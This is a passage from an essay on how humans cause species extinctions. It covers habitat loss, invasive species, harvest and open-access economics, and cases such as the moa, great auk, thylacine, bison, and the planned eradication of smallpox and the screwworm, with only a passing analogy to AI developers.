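Habitat conversion is the simplest cause. People drain a lake, dam a river, plough a grassland or build on a shore, and the species that lived only there die out. The long-spine bream, a fish of Turkey and Syria, disappeared in the early 20th century after people drained most of the lake and marshes it lived in. In Romania, the snail *Microcolpia parreyssii* lived in a single lake fed by warm springs, which dried up almost completely in 2014 because people had pumped out too much groundwater. The last captive snail died in 2016. Fräßdorf reports both cases. Freshwater species are particularly vulnerable because they cannot cross dry land to another river and because people want the water. Nitnaware, in *44% of freshwater molluscs are threatened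 with extinction*, names drought and water extraction as the pressures on them.

Introduced species kill native ones by eating them, taking their food and bringing diseases that the native species can't resist. Australia has lost more than 40 mammal species since European settlement, and cats and red foxes are among the main causes. In the 1970s, officials released a predatory snail, the rosy wolfsnail, on Tahiti and nearby Moorea to control another introduced snail that was damaging crops. The wolfsnail ate the native *Partula* snails, and within about ten years all of Moorea's *Partula* species had disappeared from the wild. The Red List now includes 32 extinct species of *Partula*, more than of any other genus.

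Hunting and fishing have wiped out some species since 1500 and contributed to the extinction of others, including the slender-billed curlew, which also lost wetlands to drainage, as Fräßdorf's *IUCN Red List 2025* (2025) describes. Pollution and climate change have caused fewer confirmed extinctions. Pesticides and fertilisers may have helped wipe out the Madeira large white, a butterfly last seen in 1986, but an introduced virus or parasitic wasp might equally have been responsible. The clearest climate case is the Bramble Cay melomys, a rodent that lived on one low sandbank between Australia and New Guinea. Rising seas and storm surges killed most of the plants it depended on, and nobody has seen it since 2009.

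The causes of species loss rank differently for past extinctions than for present threats. In its 2019 *Global Assessment Report*, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses biodiversity research for governments, ranked five pressures on nature by their recent worldwide effect. Changes in the use of land and sea came first, followed by hunting, fishing and logging, then climate change, pollution and, last, invasive species. Land use was the leading pressure on land and in fresh water, and fishing was the leading pressure in the sea. But the 2023 IPBES report on invasive species found that they had contributed to 60 per cent of recorded extinctions and were the only cause of 16 per cent.

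IPBES found that 90 per cent of the extinctions involving invasive species happened on islands. Many island birds had evolved without ground-hunting mammals, so they nested within reach of rats and had no habit of fleeing. Their populations were also small enough for one introduced predator species to reach every bird. Saban and Wiens found that most recorded extinctions on continents were of freshwater species, and that habitat loss was the usual cause there. They also found that past extinctions are a poor guide to which species are in danger now. They saw no sign that climate change had raised extinction rates over the last 200 years, though this does not show that a much warmer climate would be harmless.

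Today's threats also overlap. Sean Maxwell and colleagues (2016), in *The ravages of guns, nets and bulldozers*, looked at more than 8,000 threatened or near-threatened species. Overexploitation, which includes logging, affected 72 per cent of them and agriculture 62 per cent. Invasive species and disease affected about a quarter, and climate change 19 per cent. Most of the species faced more than one threat, so protecting an animal from hunting may not save it if farmers are also clearing its forest.

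### Measuring competition for resources

When people say that humans outcompete other species, they often leave the contested resource unnamed. For most life on land it is the growth of plants. Plants use sunlight to make new material, and what remains after their own respiration is called net primary production. Nearly every land animal and fungus lives on this material, directly or by eating something that does. Ecologists measure the human share as the "human appropriation of net primary production", usually in tonnes of carbon a year:

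human appropriation = what would grow without people − what is left after people have used the land and taken their harvest

Suppose a hectare of natural forest would produce 10 tonnes a year. A farmer clears it and plants a crop that produces 6 tonnes, of which the farmer harvests 4. That leaves 2 tonnes for other species, so the human appropriation is 8 tonnes, or 80 per cent. Half of this is the harvest, and half is growth lost because the crop is less productive than the forest. Water and fertiliser can make up for some or all of the lost growth, and with enough of them a field can produce more than the natural vegetation would.

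Fridolin Krausmann and colleagues (2013), in *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century*, estimated that humans appropriated 13 per cent of the potential plant growth on land in 1910 and 25 per cent in 2005. The human population roughly quadrupled over the same period, but the amount appropriated per person fell, mainly because farmers got more food from each hectare. The measure does not show how many species have died out as a result, because the same loss affects species differently. A common deer might lose a quarter of its food and survive in smaller numbers, while a beetle that lives only in a forest cleared for farmland would die out.

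Biomass, the total mass of living things, also shows the result of this competition. In *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018), Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that humans make up about 36 per cent of the mass of all mammals, livestock (mainly cattle and pigs) about 60 per cent, and wild mammals the remaining 4 per cent. Tegmark's figure of 83 per cent, the estimated fall in the mass of wild mammals since before the Late Quaternary extinctions, comes from the same paper.

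Lior Greenspoon and colleagues refined these estimates in *The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023), which puts humans at about 390 million tonnes and livestock at 630 million, compared with about 20 million for wild land mammals and 40 million for marine mammals. This lowers the share of humans and livestock only slightly, to about 94 per cent. In *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), they estimated that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in total in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domestic mammals. The mass of wild mammals has since fallen by more than half, while that of people and domestic mammals has grown to about 1,100 million tonnes.

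In *Megafauna biomass tradeoff as a driver of Quaternary and future extinctions* (2008), Barnosky used similar figures to argue that ecosystems have limited energy to support large animals, so as one large species takes more of it, less remains for the others. He estimated that the combined mass of humans and other megafauna collapsed during the Late Quaternary extinctions and did not recover until around the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people and their livestock made up much of it. It then rose far above its earlier level because fossil fuels gave people energy beyond what ecosystems supplied.

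The trade-off describes the long-term outcome well but is a weak explanation of the first collapse. A few million hunters weighing 50 kg each had a total mass of a few hundred thousand tonnes, about one per cent of that of today's depleted wild land mammals. They could not have starved the mammoths by eating the mammoths' food, and Barnosky's own account of the extinctions includes hunting and climate. Since the 1850s people and domestic mammals have gained several times the mass that wild mammals have lost, so the later exchange was not one for one either. Much of the wild loss was at sea, where whalers killed the animals directly.

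Krueger's point about competition therefore fits some losses much better than others. It fits the drained lakes, the ploughed grasslands and the decline of many species that still exist. It fits the island extinctions less well because, although people there did take land, rats, cats and snails did much of the killing, often in places that people had no use for.

### Christmas Island

People settled most islands long before anyone recorded the wildlife there, but nobody lived on Christmas Island, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean, until Britain annexed it in 1888. The island proved to be rich in phosphate, a raw material for fertiliser. It had five mammal species found nowhere else: two rats, a shrew, a flying fox and a small insect-eating bat called a pipistrelle. According to Fräßdorf, only the flying fox is left.

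The island's two native rat species disappeared first. Charles Andrews, a naturalist from the British Museum who stayed on the island in 1897 and 1898, found that one of them, Maclear's rat, was abundant. Black rats came ashore around 1899, probably from a ship bringing supplies for the mine. Within a few years people saw native rats crawling about sick in daylight, and when Andrews returned in 1908 he could find neither species. Kelly Wyatt and colleagues (2008) later tested museum specimens for trypanosomes, parasites that live in the blood. They found the parasite's DNA in some native rats collected after the black rats arrived and in none collected before. The sample was small, but the result fits the reports of sick animals, and competition for food is unlikely to have killed two abundant species so quickly.

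Mining companies later cleared about a quarter of the island's forest. Ships and settlers also brought cats, the yellow crazy ant and, in the 1980s, the wolf snake, which eats small reptiles and mammals. The ants formed colonies across whole stretches of forest and killed millions of the red land crabs that keep the forest floor clear. This changed the habitat even in unmined forest. The shrew, already rare, was last recorded in 1985. Researchers cannot say how much of its decline was due to disease, clearing or any one of the introduced animals, because these pressures overlapped and few people were studying the shrew.

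Biologists watched the Christmas Island pipistrelle disappear. The bat was still common in the 1980s, but surveys from the 1990s onwards showed its numbers falling. The Australian government listed it as critically endangered in 2006 but did not approve an attempt to catch the remaining bats for captive breeding until 2009. The team that arrived that August detected only one bat and failed to catch it. Nobody has recorded the species since 26 August 2009. People had not hunted the bat, and the settlers who brought in its likely predators could not have foreseen the result. But officials knew it was in danger for years before it disappeared, so ignorance explains the start of its decline much better than the failure to save it.

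## How can people who do not aim at an extinction cause one?

Nobody hunted the Christmas Island pipistrelle, but people can also wipe out a species they do hunt without meaning to. Each hunter decides only whether to kill the next animal, but whether the species survives depends on how many animals all the hunters kill and how fast the animals breed.

### How many animals can people take?

Ecologists often describe a hunted population with the equation for logistic growth, minus the yearly kill:

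dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − H

N is the number of animals, r is their maximum growth rate, K is the number the land can support, and H is the number that people kill each year. The left side, dN/dt, is the yearly change in N. A small population has plenty of food and grows at almost rate r. As N approaches K, food runs short and growth falls to zero.

Growth is therefore zero when N is 0 or K, and it peaks halfway between, at K/2. Substituting K/2 for N gives growth of r × K/2 × 1/2, or rK/4. This is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest number people can take each year without the population shrinking indefinitely.

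Suppose the land can support 10,000 animals of each of two species. For a slow breeder with an intrinsic growth rate (r) of 0.03 per year, the maximum sustainable yield is 75 animals a year. For a fast breeder with r = 0.5, it is 1,250. If people killed 80 of each every year, the fast breeder would settle at about 9,800 animals and the slow breeder would die out. Slow-breeding large animals can therefore disappear first even if hunters don't prefer them.

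The slow breeder would take about 680 years to die out:

| Years of hunting | Animals left | Yearly growth before hunting | Yearly change after a kill of 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 | −80 |
| 40 | 8,000 | 48 | −32 |
| 170 | 6,000 | 72 | −8 |
| 340 | 5,000 | 75 | −5 |
| 510 | 4,000 | 72 | −8 |
| 640 | 2,000 | 48 | −32 |
| 665 | 1,000 | 27 | −53 |
| 680 | 0 | – | – |

Suppose that 20 bands of hunters share the land and each band kills four animals a year. They might notice the decline in the first few decades, but the decline then slows for centuries. If a hunter started when there were 5,100 animals, 4,900 would remain after 40 years, a change nobody could detect without a careful count. The last 1,000 animals disappear in about 15 years.

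The herd would have survived if six of the 20 bands had each spared one animal a year from the start, bringing the annual kill down to 74. If they had waited until only 4,000 animals were left, the herd would have been growing by just 72 a year, and a kill of 74 would still have wiped it out.

A sustainable rate of hunting can also become unsustainable if the habitat changes. The herd can sustain a kill of 70 a year while the land supports 10,000 animals. If fire, farming or a change in climate reduces that number to 9,000, the maximum sustainable yield falls to 67.5, and continuing to kill 70 a year leads to extinction. Hunting and climate could have combined in this way in the Late Quaternary extinctions.

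### Why scarcity did not stop the hunters

The example assumes that the bands keep killing 80 animals a year however few remain. Real hunters find fewer animals as their prey becomes rare. A predator that depends on one kind of prey will usually go hungry and decline in number before it finds the last one, which gives the prey a chance to recover. People who hunted an animal to extinction and survived must have had something else to eat.

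*Megafauna extinction* (Bulte, Horan and Shogren, 2006) explores this question with an economic model of Ice Age North America. Households in the model divide their time between hunting, growing or gathering plants, and making other goods. The human population grows when people have more food than they need to survive and shrinks when they have less. When megafauna were the only prey, the human population grew, ran short of food and declined, and eventually both populations stabilised. Adding an early form of farming increased the human population by 25 per cent but reduced the megafauna by only 9 per cent.

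The result changed when Bulte and colleagues added small game, such as deer and hares, to the model. The megafauna then died out in every case they reported, even when they altered the main assumptions by a third in the megafauna's favour. Under the model's standard assumptions, the megafauna would have needed a maximum growth rate above 31 per cent a year to survive. They give rates of 7 per cent for elephants and 16 per cent for rhinos.

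People who hunt small game are more dangerous to megafauna than farmers are, because they might meet a mammoth while looking for deer, which won't happen to someone working in a field. Suppose that hunters who live mainly on deer also kill 4 per cent of the mammoths each year. If the herd can grow by at most 3 per cent a year, it will shrink by at least 1 per cent a year until none are left, even though the hunters kill fewer mammoths as the herd gets smaller.

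This explanation depends on hunters killing large animals while out for small ones. When Bulte and colleagues assumed that people hunted the two completely separately, such as small animals by day and large ones by night, people stopped looking for megafauna once they became scarce, and the herds recovered. If the two hunts overlapped even partly, extinction was again possible, though slower. They compare the hunters to the brown tree snake, which people accidentally brought to Guam. The snake can live on the island's abundant lizards, so it stays common while it wipes out the birds.

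Foraging theory, which predicts what an animal or person should eat to get the most food for the effort, gives another reason to expect hunters to kill rare animals. In the standard "prey model", a hunter should always take the most rewarding prey on meeting it, however rare it is. Its rarity affects only whether the hunter should also take less rewarding prey. Wolfe and Broughton (2021), in *More on overkill, the associational critique, and the North American megafaunal record*, found that species more common in the fossil record were also more common at the places where people killed or scavenged megafauna, and that extinct and surviving species followed the same trend. This is consistent with the model but supports it only weakly, because some of the animals may have been dead already when people found them.

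Surovell (2026), in *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations*, used the logistic equation to simulate a hunted population of 100,000 animals the size of an extinct North American camel. The simulation began with 100 people, whose population grew by up to 1 per cent a year towards a limit of 10,000. He assumed that people switched to other foods as the animals became scarce, so human numbers kept growing. Each person killed an average of 0.75 animals a year. With a growth rate of 14 per cent, the animals could sustain at most 3,500 kills a year. The hunters would exceed that only once there were about 4,700 of them, after roughly 450 years, and the last animal died in year 514.

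Surovell then tried 10,000 random combinations of assumptions, and the prey died out in 99.1 per cent of them. In the exceptions, there were few people, they hunted little, and the prey was abundant and bred quickly. But Surovell deliberately modelled an extinction by overkill, because he wanted to know how accurately archaeologists could date one. The 99.1 per cent depends on the range of conditions he chose and is not the probability that hunters wiped out any real species.

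Heavy reliance on giant animals, such as Potter's team describes, would not have protected them if people could switch to other food.

### Alroy's simulation of North America

The best-known simulation of overkill is Alroy's, from 2001. He modelled 41 species of large plant-eater separately, along with a growing human population. He assumed that people multiplied slowly, put limited effort into hunting and killed animals at random, regardless of species. Even low levels of hunting were enough to cause a mass extinction in the simulation. Scientific American's *Humans Drove Mammoths and Other Megafauna to Extinction* reports that the model correctly predicted whether a species would survive in 32 of the 41 cases.

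Most of North America's largest plant-eaters died out, so a model that predicted extinction for every species would also get many right. This makes the score of 32 less impressive. Alroy had to look outside the model to explain some of the survivors. In a university press release, *Humans Hunted Mammals to Extinction in North America* (Gallessich, 2001), he suggests that moose, elk and bison lived over a wider area and may have learned to avoid people because their ancestors had lived alongside humans in Europe and Asia.

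Bulte and colleagues object that the people in Alroy's model and earlier ones do little except hunt and have children, so the models cannot explain why people kept hunting animals that were getting harder to find. They accept Alroy's conclusion but suggest that small game explains why the hunting continued.

Nagaoka, Rick and Wolverton (2018), in *The overkill model and its impact on environmental research*, reject more of the argument. They say the overkill hypothesis assumes that humans were unusually efficient hunters and that continental megafauna were unprepared for them, but nobody has demonstrated either. They also point to evidence that many early Americans lived on small game, fish and other foods that were much more common than megafauna. This objection is weaker than it seems, because in the model by Bulte and colleagues, a varied diet lets hunters survive the loss of a species.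 The first objection is stronger, because if the animals quickly learned to flee, hunters might never have exceeded the maximum sustainable yield.

Alroy concluded that the extinctions were unavoidable and called the model a "parable of resource exploitation". But they are unavoidable in the model only because nobody in it decides to hunt less. He also said that the extinctions took about 1,000 years, so people did not realise what was happening until it was too late. This is plausible because most of the decline in the worked example is slow, but his simulation did not model what people noticed.

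### The moa of New Zealand

The moa, New Zealand's giant flightless birds, died out much faster. People reached the islands so recently that researchers can date both the settlement and the extinction quite precisely. *Vital evidence*, a study of radiocarbon dating in New Zealand, reports that recent research dates the first settlement to the mid to late 13th century.

George Perry and colleagues dated moa eggshells and bones from the South Island. They found that people there began hunting moa after a volcanic eruption in about 1314, according to Archaeology Magazine's *The Arrival of People Doomed New Zealand’s Moa* (2014). The birds were gone from the island's lowlands by the end of that century, and all moa were probably extinct by 1425. *Vital evidence* puts the extinction slightly later, with moa gone from the North Island by the mid-15th century and from the South Island soon after.

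Very few people were involved in the extinction of New Zealand's moa. In *An extremely low-density human population exterminated New Zealand moa* (2014), Richard Holdaway and colleagues estimated that New Zealand had no more than 2,000 people, or about one per 100 square kilometres, before moa disappeared from the habitable parts of the eastern South Island. A press release about the research, *New Zealand's moa were exterminated by an extremely low-density human population* (2014), gives a maximum of 2,500 people by the time the last moa died. Holdaway and colleagues conclude that models of megafaunal extinction need not include dense human populations.

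These population figures are calculated from genetic estimates of the number of first settlers, and nobody can check them against a census. An average density also doesn't show how people spread out. The model in *Reconstructing colonization dynamics to establish how human activities transformed island biodiversity* suggests that people spread more slowly across the South Island than across the North, and that they moved from east to west in the South Island. Hunting of moa could therefore have been far heavier in one valley than the average implies and absent in another.

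Slow breeding made the moa especially vulnerable. They lived long, had few young and had never faced a predator as efficient as humans, according to Science News' *Few humans were needed to wipe out New Zealand’s moa*. Sean Tomlinson and colleagues used fossils and computer models to reconstruct how six moa species disappeared. They attributed the extinctions to people frequently taking both the birds and their eggs, according to Cosmos' *Human hunting wiped out the flightless moa*.

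Besides hunting, Holdaway and colleagues blame the removal of habitat, and the settlers also brought rats and dogs. Archaeology Magazine's *No Moa* notes that an earlier model by Holdaway and Chris Jacomb left out attacks by rats and dogs. Including those attacks would make the model's moa die out sooner, perhaps sooner than the real birds did. In that case, there may have been fewer settlers at first than the model assumed, or the moa may have been more resilient. The moa are therefore strong evidence that a small human population can quickly wipe out large animals, but they do not show how many of the deaths hunting alone caused. They are also weaker evidence about continents, where large animals already had other predators and more room to escape.

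The speed of the extinction makes it harder to blame ignorance. Settlers who hunted moa in the lowlands as children could have lived to see none left there. They may not have known whether more birds survived elsewhere, but they would have known that moa were becoming scarce. They could survive without moa because they had other food, including fish and garden crops. Still, people who see a valuable animal disappearing might be expected to protect what is left.

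### Restraint under open access

People often fail to protect a shared resource because nobody can be sure of benefiting from restraint. Under open access, nobody can keep others from hunting, so an animal that one hunter spares is available to the next.

If one of the 20 bands spared a pregnant cow, it would give up all of her meat. If she lived and bred, any of the 20 bands might kill her young, so the band that spared her could expect only about a twentieth of the benefit. Another band might also kill her the following week, in which case sparing her would achieve nothing. The bands are in a prisoner's dilemma, like the AI executives Russell describes.

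More knowledge would not solve this problem. A hunter who knows that the herd is shrinking and wants it to survive might still kill the cow, because somebody else probably will otherwise, and the hunter cannot control what the others do.

Economists have studied the problem at least since 1954, when H. Scott Gordon analysed fishing grounds open to everyone. *Economics of species extinction*, a review of the field, cites his analysis among early work on managing renewable resources. Gordon argued that boats would keep joining a profitable fishery until the catch barely covered the cost of fishing. This wastes much of the fishery's value but does not necessarily wipe out the fish, because boats stop going out when there are too few fish to pay for the trip.

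Open access is therefore most dangerous when hunters have another reason to make the trip. A hunter would not spend weeks searching for the last 50 mammoths, but one already out hunting deer can kill a mammoth with little extra effort. Bulte and colleagues describe the same pattern among modern poachers in Africa, who would lose money hunting only rhinos but shoot the rhinos they meet while looking for elephants.

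Nobody knows to what extent Ice Age hunters had open access to their prey. Bulte and colleagues assume that access was open and that people decided how to spend their time without planning years ahead. Some bands may have defended territories or had rules about hunting, but such rules would have protected the prey only if neighbouring bands also followed them or the animals stayed in one band's territory.

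### What a sole owner would do

Giving the whole herd to one owner removes the problem of competition, because animals the owner spares will still belong to the owner next year. But even then, an owner interested only in profit may do best by killing every animal, as the mathematician Colin Clark showed in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973).

The owner can either leave animals alive to breed or sell them now and invest the money. The discount rate, d, is the yearly rate at which the owner values future income less than present income. An owner who can earn 5 per cent a year on other investments has d = 0.05. In the simplest case, killing an animal costs nothing and every animal sells for the same price.

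When the herd has N animals, keeping one more alive adds r(1 − 2N/K) animals to its yearly growth. It pays to keep extra animals as long as this return is higher than d. The best size for the herd is where the two are equal:

r(1 − 2N/K) = d, so N = (K/2)(1 − d/r)

If d is zero, the owner keeps K/2 animals and takes the maximum sustainable yield forever. As d rises, the owner keeps fewer animals. Once d exceeds r, the formula gives a negative number, which means the owner should keep none.

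With K = 10,000, r = 0.03 and d = 0.05, the formula gives about −3,333, so the owner sells the whole herd. Selling all 10,000 animals at once brings in the price of 10,000 animals. Selling 5,000 at once and then 75 a year forever is worth the price of only 6,500 animals today, because the later sales add just 75/0.05, or 1,500. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the owner would keep about 3,333 animals. If the animal were the fast breeder, with r = 0.5, the owner would keep 4,500 even at 5 per cent.

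Clark applied this reasoning to blue whales, which breed so slowly that the money from killing them, once invested, could grow faster than the whale population. Sinn (1982) points out that Clark stressed that further conditions must hold, so the result does not mean that owners usually wipe out slow-breeding animals.

The simple formula assumes that selling the entire herd would not lower the price, that the last animal costs no more to kill than the first, and that growth, prices and the discount rate are certain. If the last few animals cost more to find than they would sell for, the owner will leave them alone. Sinn added one assumption from Gordon's work on fisheries to a similar model by the economist Vernon Smith, and found that this was enough to make preserving even a very slow-growing species the best choice.

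Prices and herd size also matter. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, dropped the assumption that each extra animal brings the same benefit. They found that extinction was still the best choice when the discount rate exceeded the species' growth potential, but only if the herd started small. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, added a minimum number of animals below which the species cannot survive. A small enough herd is then worth more dead than alive at any discount rate, so even a very patient owner would kill all of it.

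The assumption that matters most for the extinction precedent is that a living animal has no value to the owner except as a source of future sales. Suppose instead that each living animal is worth something to the owner every year, perhaps because visitors pay to see it or because the owner likes having it around. Write this yearly value as a fraction v of the animal's sale price. The best size for the herd becomes:

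N = (K/2)(1 − (d − v)/r)

With r = 0.03 and d = 0.05, the owner keeps some animals only if v is above 0.02, or 2 per cent of the sale price a year. The owner keeps about 1,667 animals if v is 0.03, but still keeps none if v is 0.01. An owner can therefore place some value on the animals' survival and still find it best to kill them all.

Hunters can cause an extinction just by failing to coordinate, if the animals breed slowly, the hunters can live on other food, and killing the last animals takes little effort. But a single owner with complete control might also wipe out the animals. If a chief took command of 20 bands that hunt the same herd, the bands would no longer have to race each other for the remaining animals. The herd would still survive only if the chief was patient enough to wait for it to breed or valued it enough to keep it alive. It is therefore not safe to assume that one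 controller, human or AI, would be less dangerous than many competitors.

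## Were any extinctions deliberate?

People have set out to exterminate a few species and succeeded, but such cases are rare. More often they killed animals for some other purpose, or did not mean to kill any at all. The cases fall into four groups:

| Kind of case | What people intended | Example | Evidence of motive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accidental loss | To kill no animal of that species | Christmas Island pipistrelle | Nobody hunted the bat, and biologists tried to save it |
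| Killing for use | To take individuals for food, feathers or fur | Passenger pigeon | Hunters sold the birds as cheap food |
| Knowing loss | To take individuals, while believing that the species might end | Guadalupe caracara, a Mexican bird of prey | A hunter told a newspaper that he had caught four of the last seven |
| Extermination | To end the species | Smallpox virus | Governments announced the goal and paid for it |

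One species can belong to several groups if different people killed it for different reasons. Its extinction can also accidentally cause that of another species, as when a louse that lived only on the Guadalupe caracara apparently died out with the bird.

### The passenger pigeon and the great auk

Eastern North America probably had billions of passenger pigeons in the early 19th century. They nested in huge colonies, and railways later took hunters to the colonies and dead birds to the cities. In *Closing History of the Guadalupe Caracara*, Abbott recalled in 1933 that traders had sold the pigeons for five cents a dozen. The hunters wanted meat to sell and had no reason to want the supply to end.

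At first, hunters had little reason to think that the passenger pigeon could go extinct. A committee of the Ohio Senate concluded in 1857 that the bird needed no protection. That belief was harder to excuse by the late 1870s, when the decline was visible and a few people were trying to enforce game laws at the nesting sites. The wild birds were gone soon after 1900, and the last captive one died in Cincinnati in 1914.

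The great auk, a large flightless seabird of the North Atlantic, also died out mainly because people killed it for food and feathers. Thomas, Carvalho and colleagues (2019) report in *Demographic reconstruction from ancient DNA supports rapid extinction of the great auk* that people had eaten the birds and their eggs since prehistoric times. European sailors began killing them in large numbers off Newfoundland around 1500, and feather traders joined in towards the end of the 18th century.

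The team compared DNA from 41 auks, some of which lived up to 15,000 years ago, to find out whether the species was already declining before 1500. They found no sign that it was. However, a fall in numbers over a few centuries would leave little trace in the DNA, so the result does not show when the collapse happened.

The team also simulated 350 years of hunting, starting with two million birds and making assumptions that favoured their survival. The simulated population could withstand the loss of 180,000 birds and about 26,000 eggs a year. With the egg harvest unchanged, killing 210,000 birds a year wiped it out every time. When the simulation used the higher death rate of the razorbill, the auk's closest living relative, the limit was only about 40,000 birds a year. No ship's crew could have known whether the total kill exceeded such a limit. But in 1785 the trader George Cartwright warned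 that the feather hunters on Funk Island, off Newfoundland, would leave almost no birds if nobody stopped them.

### Collecting the last specimens

Scarcity usually protects a species, but collectors weaken that protection by paying more for rarer animals. *Rarity Value and Species Extinction* (Franck Courchamp and colleagues, 2006) uses a model to show that the rising price can make it worthwhile to hunt a species until none are left.

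As great auks became rare, museums and private collectors wanted their skins and eggs. In June 1844, hunters killed the last reliably recorded breeding pair for a museum collection on Eldey, an island off Iceland. According to Pálsson's *How an Icelandic Bird Led to the Discovery of Human-Caused Extinction*, the British naturalists John Wolley and Alfred Newton went to Iceland in 1858 to look for more. Wolley, who collected eggs, may have hoped to bring one home, although the bird was reportedly in serious decline. Bad weather kept them from reaching Eldey, so they interviewed the men who had hunted there. Newton hoped for years afterward that someone would find a living auk. Collectors of the 1840s knew that the bird was rare, but they may have thought that others survived elsewhere.

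The evidence that someone knowingly helped to destroy a species is clearer for the Guadalupe caracara, which lived only on Guadalupe Island, off Mexico's Pacific coast. Harry Drent, a goat hunter, brought four live caracaras to San Diego in the late 1890s. Abbott reproduces a newspaper cutting in which Drent described catching them. According to the cutting, the species was almost extinct, with only three more on the island. Drent took the birds for money and had turned down $100 for the four because he expected to get more. He seems to have believed that he was removing most of the species.

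Drent thought that the species was nearly gone, but his count was probably too low. On 1 December 1900 the collector Rollo Beck saw 11 caracaras fly towards him on the island and shot nine of them. They were so tame that he assumed the species was abundant, and he realised only later that he had probably killed the last ones.

### Animals that people wanted gone

The caracara is also a common example of deliberate extermination. The Peregrine Fund's *Guadalupe Caracara* says that goat herders intentionally eradicated it because they believed it preyed on young goats. The organisation adds that accounts of these attacks were greatly exaggerated and that the birds probably often ate young goats that had already died.

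The evidence for an organised campaign is weak. Abbott, who collected eyewitness memories of the living bird, does not mention one. According to a proposal submitted under CITES, the treaty on trade in wildlife, scientific collectors probably worsened the decline. The herders may also have wanted only to clear the birds from their own pastures, without knowing or caring whether the species lived elsewhere.

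Farmers' hostility is better documented for the Falkland Islands wolf, the only land mammal native to those islands. Fur traders killed many of the wolves, and sheep farmers later shot and poisoned the rest. The last known wolf died in 1876. Charles Darwin, who saw the animals in the 1830s, reported that people could kill them by holding out meat in one hand and stabbing them with a knife in the other.

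The thylacine, a striped, dog-like marsupial, survived only in Tasmania by the time Europeans arrived. Sheep owners blamed it for their losses, and the Tasmanian parliament approved, by only one vote, a bounty of £1 for each dead adult. The government paid more than 2,000 bounties from 1888 to 1909. The records show that it wanted to reduce the number of thylacines, but not that it wanted to eliminate the species. Thomas Prowse and colleagues (2013), in *No need for disease*, used a population model to show that the bounties, together with the loss of habitat and prey, could have caused the extinction without an epidemic.

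The government's delay in protecting thylacines after the bounties ended is clearer evidence of indifference than the bounties themselves. Thylacines were by then so scarce that zoos competed for them, but the government did not fully protect the species until July 1936. The last known thylacine died in a Hobart zoo that September.

Conflict with dangerous animals may also have contributed to the Late Quaternary extinctions. The journalist Ed Stoddard suggests this in *The Sixth Extinction and the Anthropocene's Pleistocene origins*, though he acknowledges that he found no scientific study making the same link. The idea is plausible, since elephants and big cats still kill people and people still kill them in return, but there is hardly any evidence for or against it. Cut marks can show that somebody butchered an animal, but not whether the hunter attacked it for food or for safety. Large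 predators could have died out simply because their prey did. Evidence of early Americans' diets supports hunting for food, although people may well have been glad to have fewer dangerous animals nearby too.

### The American bison

Bison nearly went extinct, and some officials wanted the herds gone. Early settlers in the east had relied on bison for meat and robes. According to *bison in decline*, a page about the animals that the Lewis and Clark expedition encountered, the settlers began to treat bison as a nuisance once they had their own livestock and crops.

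On the Great Plains, most of the killing happened in little more than ten years, after tanners learned to turn bison hides into commercial leather. Anyone could join the hunt, and the price of hides hardly fell as more reached the market. By the late 1880s, hunters had reduced the remaining 10 to 15 million bison to fewer than 100 living wild in the Plains states.

The hide hunters wanted money, but *The Destruction of the Bison* (Isenberg, 2000) argues that federal authorities supported them because many Native Americans on the Plains lived mainly on bison and were expected to move to reservations once the herds were gone. Isenberg also blames drought, cold, competition from livestock, and earlier hunting by Native Americans, some of it for the robe trade.

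In 1874 Congress passed a bill to restrict bison hunting, but President Ulysses Grant let it lapse without signing it. *American Legal History*, a student project on the bill, says that Columbus Delano, the Secretary of the Interior, had supported destroying the herds because it would starve Native Americans into submission.

The most colourful evidence against the army is doubtful. General Philip Sheridan supposedly told the Texas legislature in 1875 to give the hunters medals with a dead buffalo on one side and a discouraged Indian on the other. The story comes from the memoirs of Cook, a former hide hunter, who introduces it with "so the story goes" (*Gen. Philip Sheridan Before the 1875 Texas Legislature*). History Is Now Magazine says that Sheridan never made the speech and that Texas was not considering any protection for the buffalo.

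Historians disagree about how much the army contributed to the slaughter of the bison. In *The Frontier Army and the Destruction of the Buffalo* (1994), David Smits argued that it took an active part, and quoted an 1881 letter in which Sheridan said he would be glad to learn that every buffalo in the northern herd was dead. William Dobak disputed this account in *The Army and the Buffalo: A Demur* (1995). Some senior officials clearly welcomed the slaughter, but the demand for hides would probably have destroyed most of the herds without their help. Those officials wanted the bison gone because of the people who depended on them, and had nothing against the animals themselves.

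### Planned eradication

The clearest exterminations are of two viruses, those that cause smallpox and rinderpest. In 1967 the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the 20th century. Health workers searched for cases and vaccinated the people around them. The virus had no animal host, and the last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. Vaccination also ended rinderpest, a disease of cattle and related animals, which international agencies declared eradicated in 2011. Both viruses still exist in laboratories.

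Smallpox and rinderpest are the only infectious diseases that people have eradicated worldwide. Both campaigns took decades of work by many governments, and a global campaign against malaria, begun in 1955, failed. Exterminating something widespread that multiplies quickly is much harder than wiping out a slow-breeding bird by accident.

New genetic techniques could make extermination easier. *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) discusses the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals and sometimes people. Aircraft release huge numbers of flies sterilized by radiation, and wild females that mate with the sterile males have no offspring. This method cleared the fly from North America and, until a recent resurgence, Central America, but using it across South America would probably cost too much.

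Researchers have therefore bred a modified strain whose females die as larvae unless they receive the antibiotic tetracycline. By withholding the antibiotic, breeders can raise only males, which makes the existing method cheaper and more effective. They could also release the males unsterilised, so that their daughters would die. A gene drive, which passes a trait to nearly all offspring instead of the usual half, could spread the trait through many generations.

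The paper's 19 authors include ethicists and conservation scientists, and most of them support the complete extinction of the screwworm. They weigh the suffering that it causes against any value that the species has in itself and its role in nature, which seems to be small. They are more cautious about other animals:

- They see no need to wipe out the *Anopheles gambiae* mosquitoes that spread malaria, because people can eliminate the malaria parasite without ending the mosquitoes.
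- They would not allow a gene drive against rats or mice on islands if it carried more than a negligible risk of ending the species worldwide.

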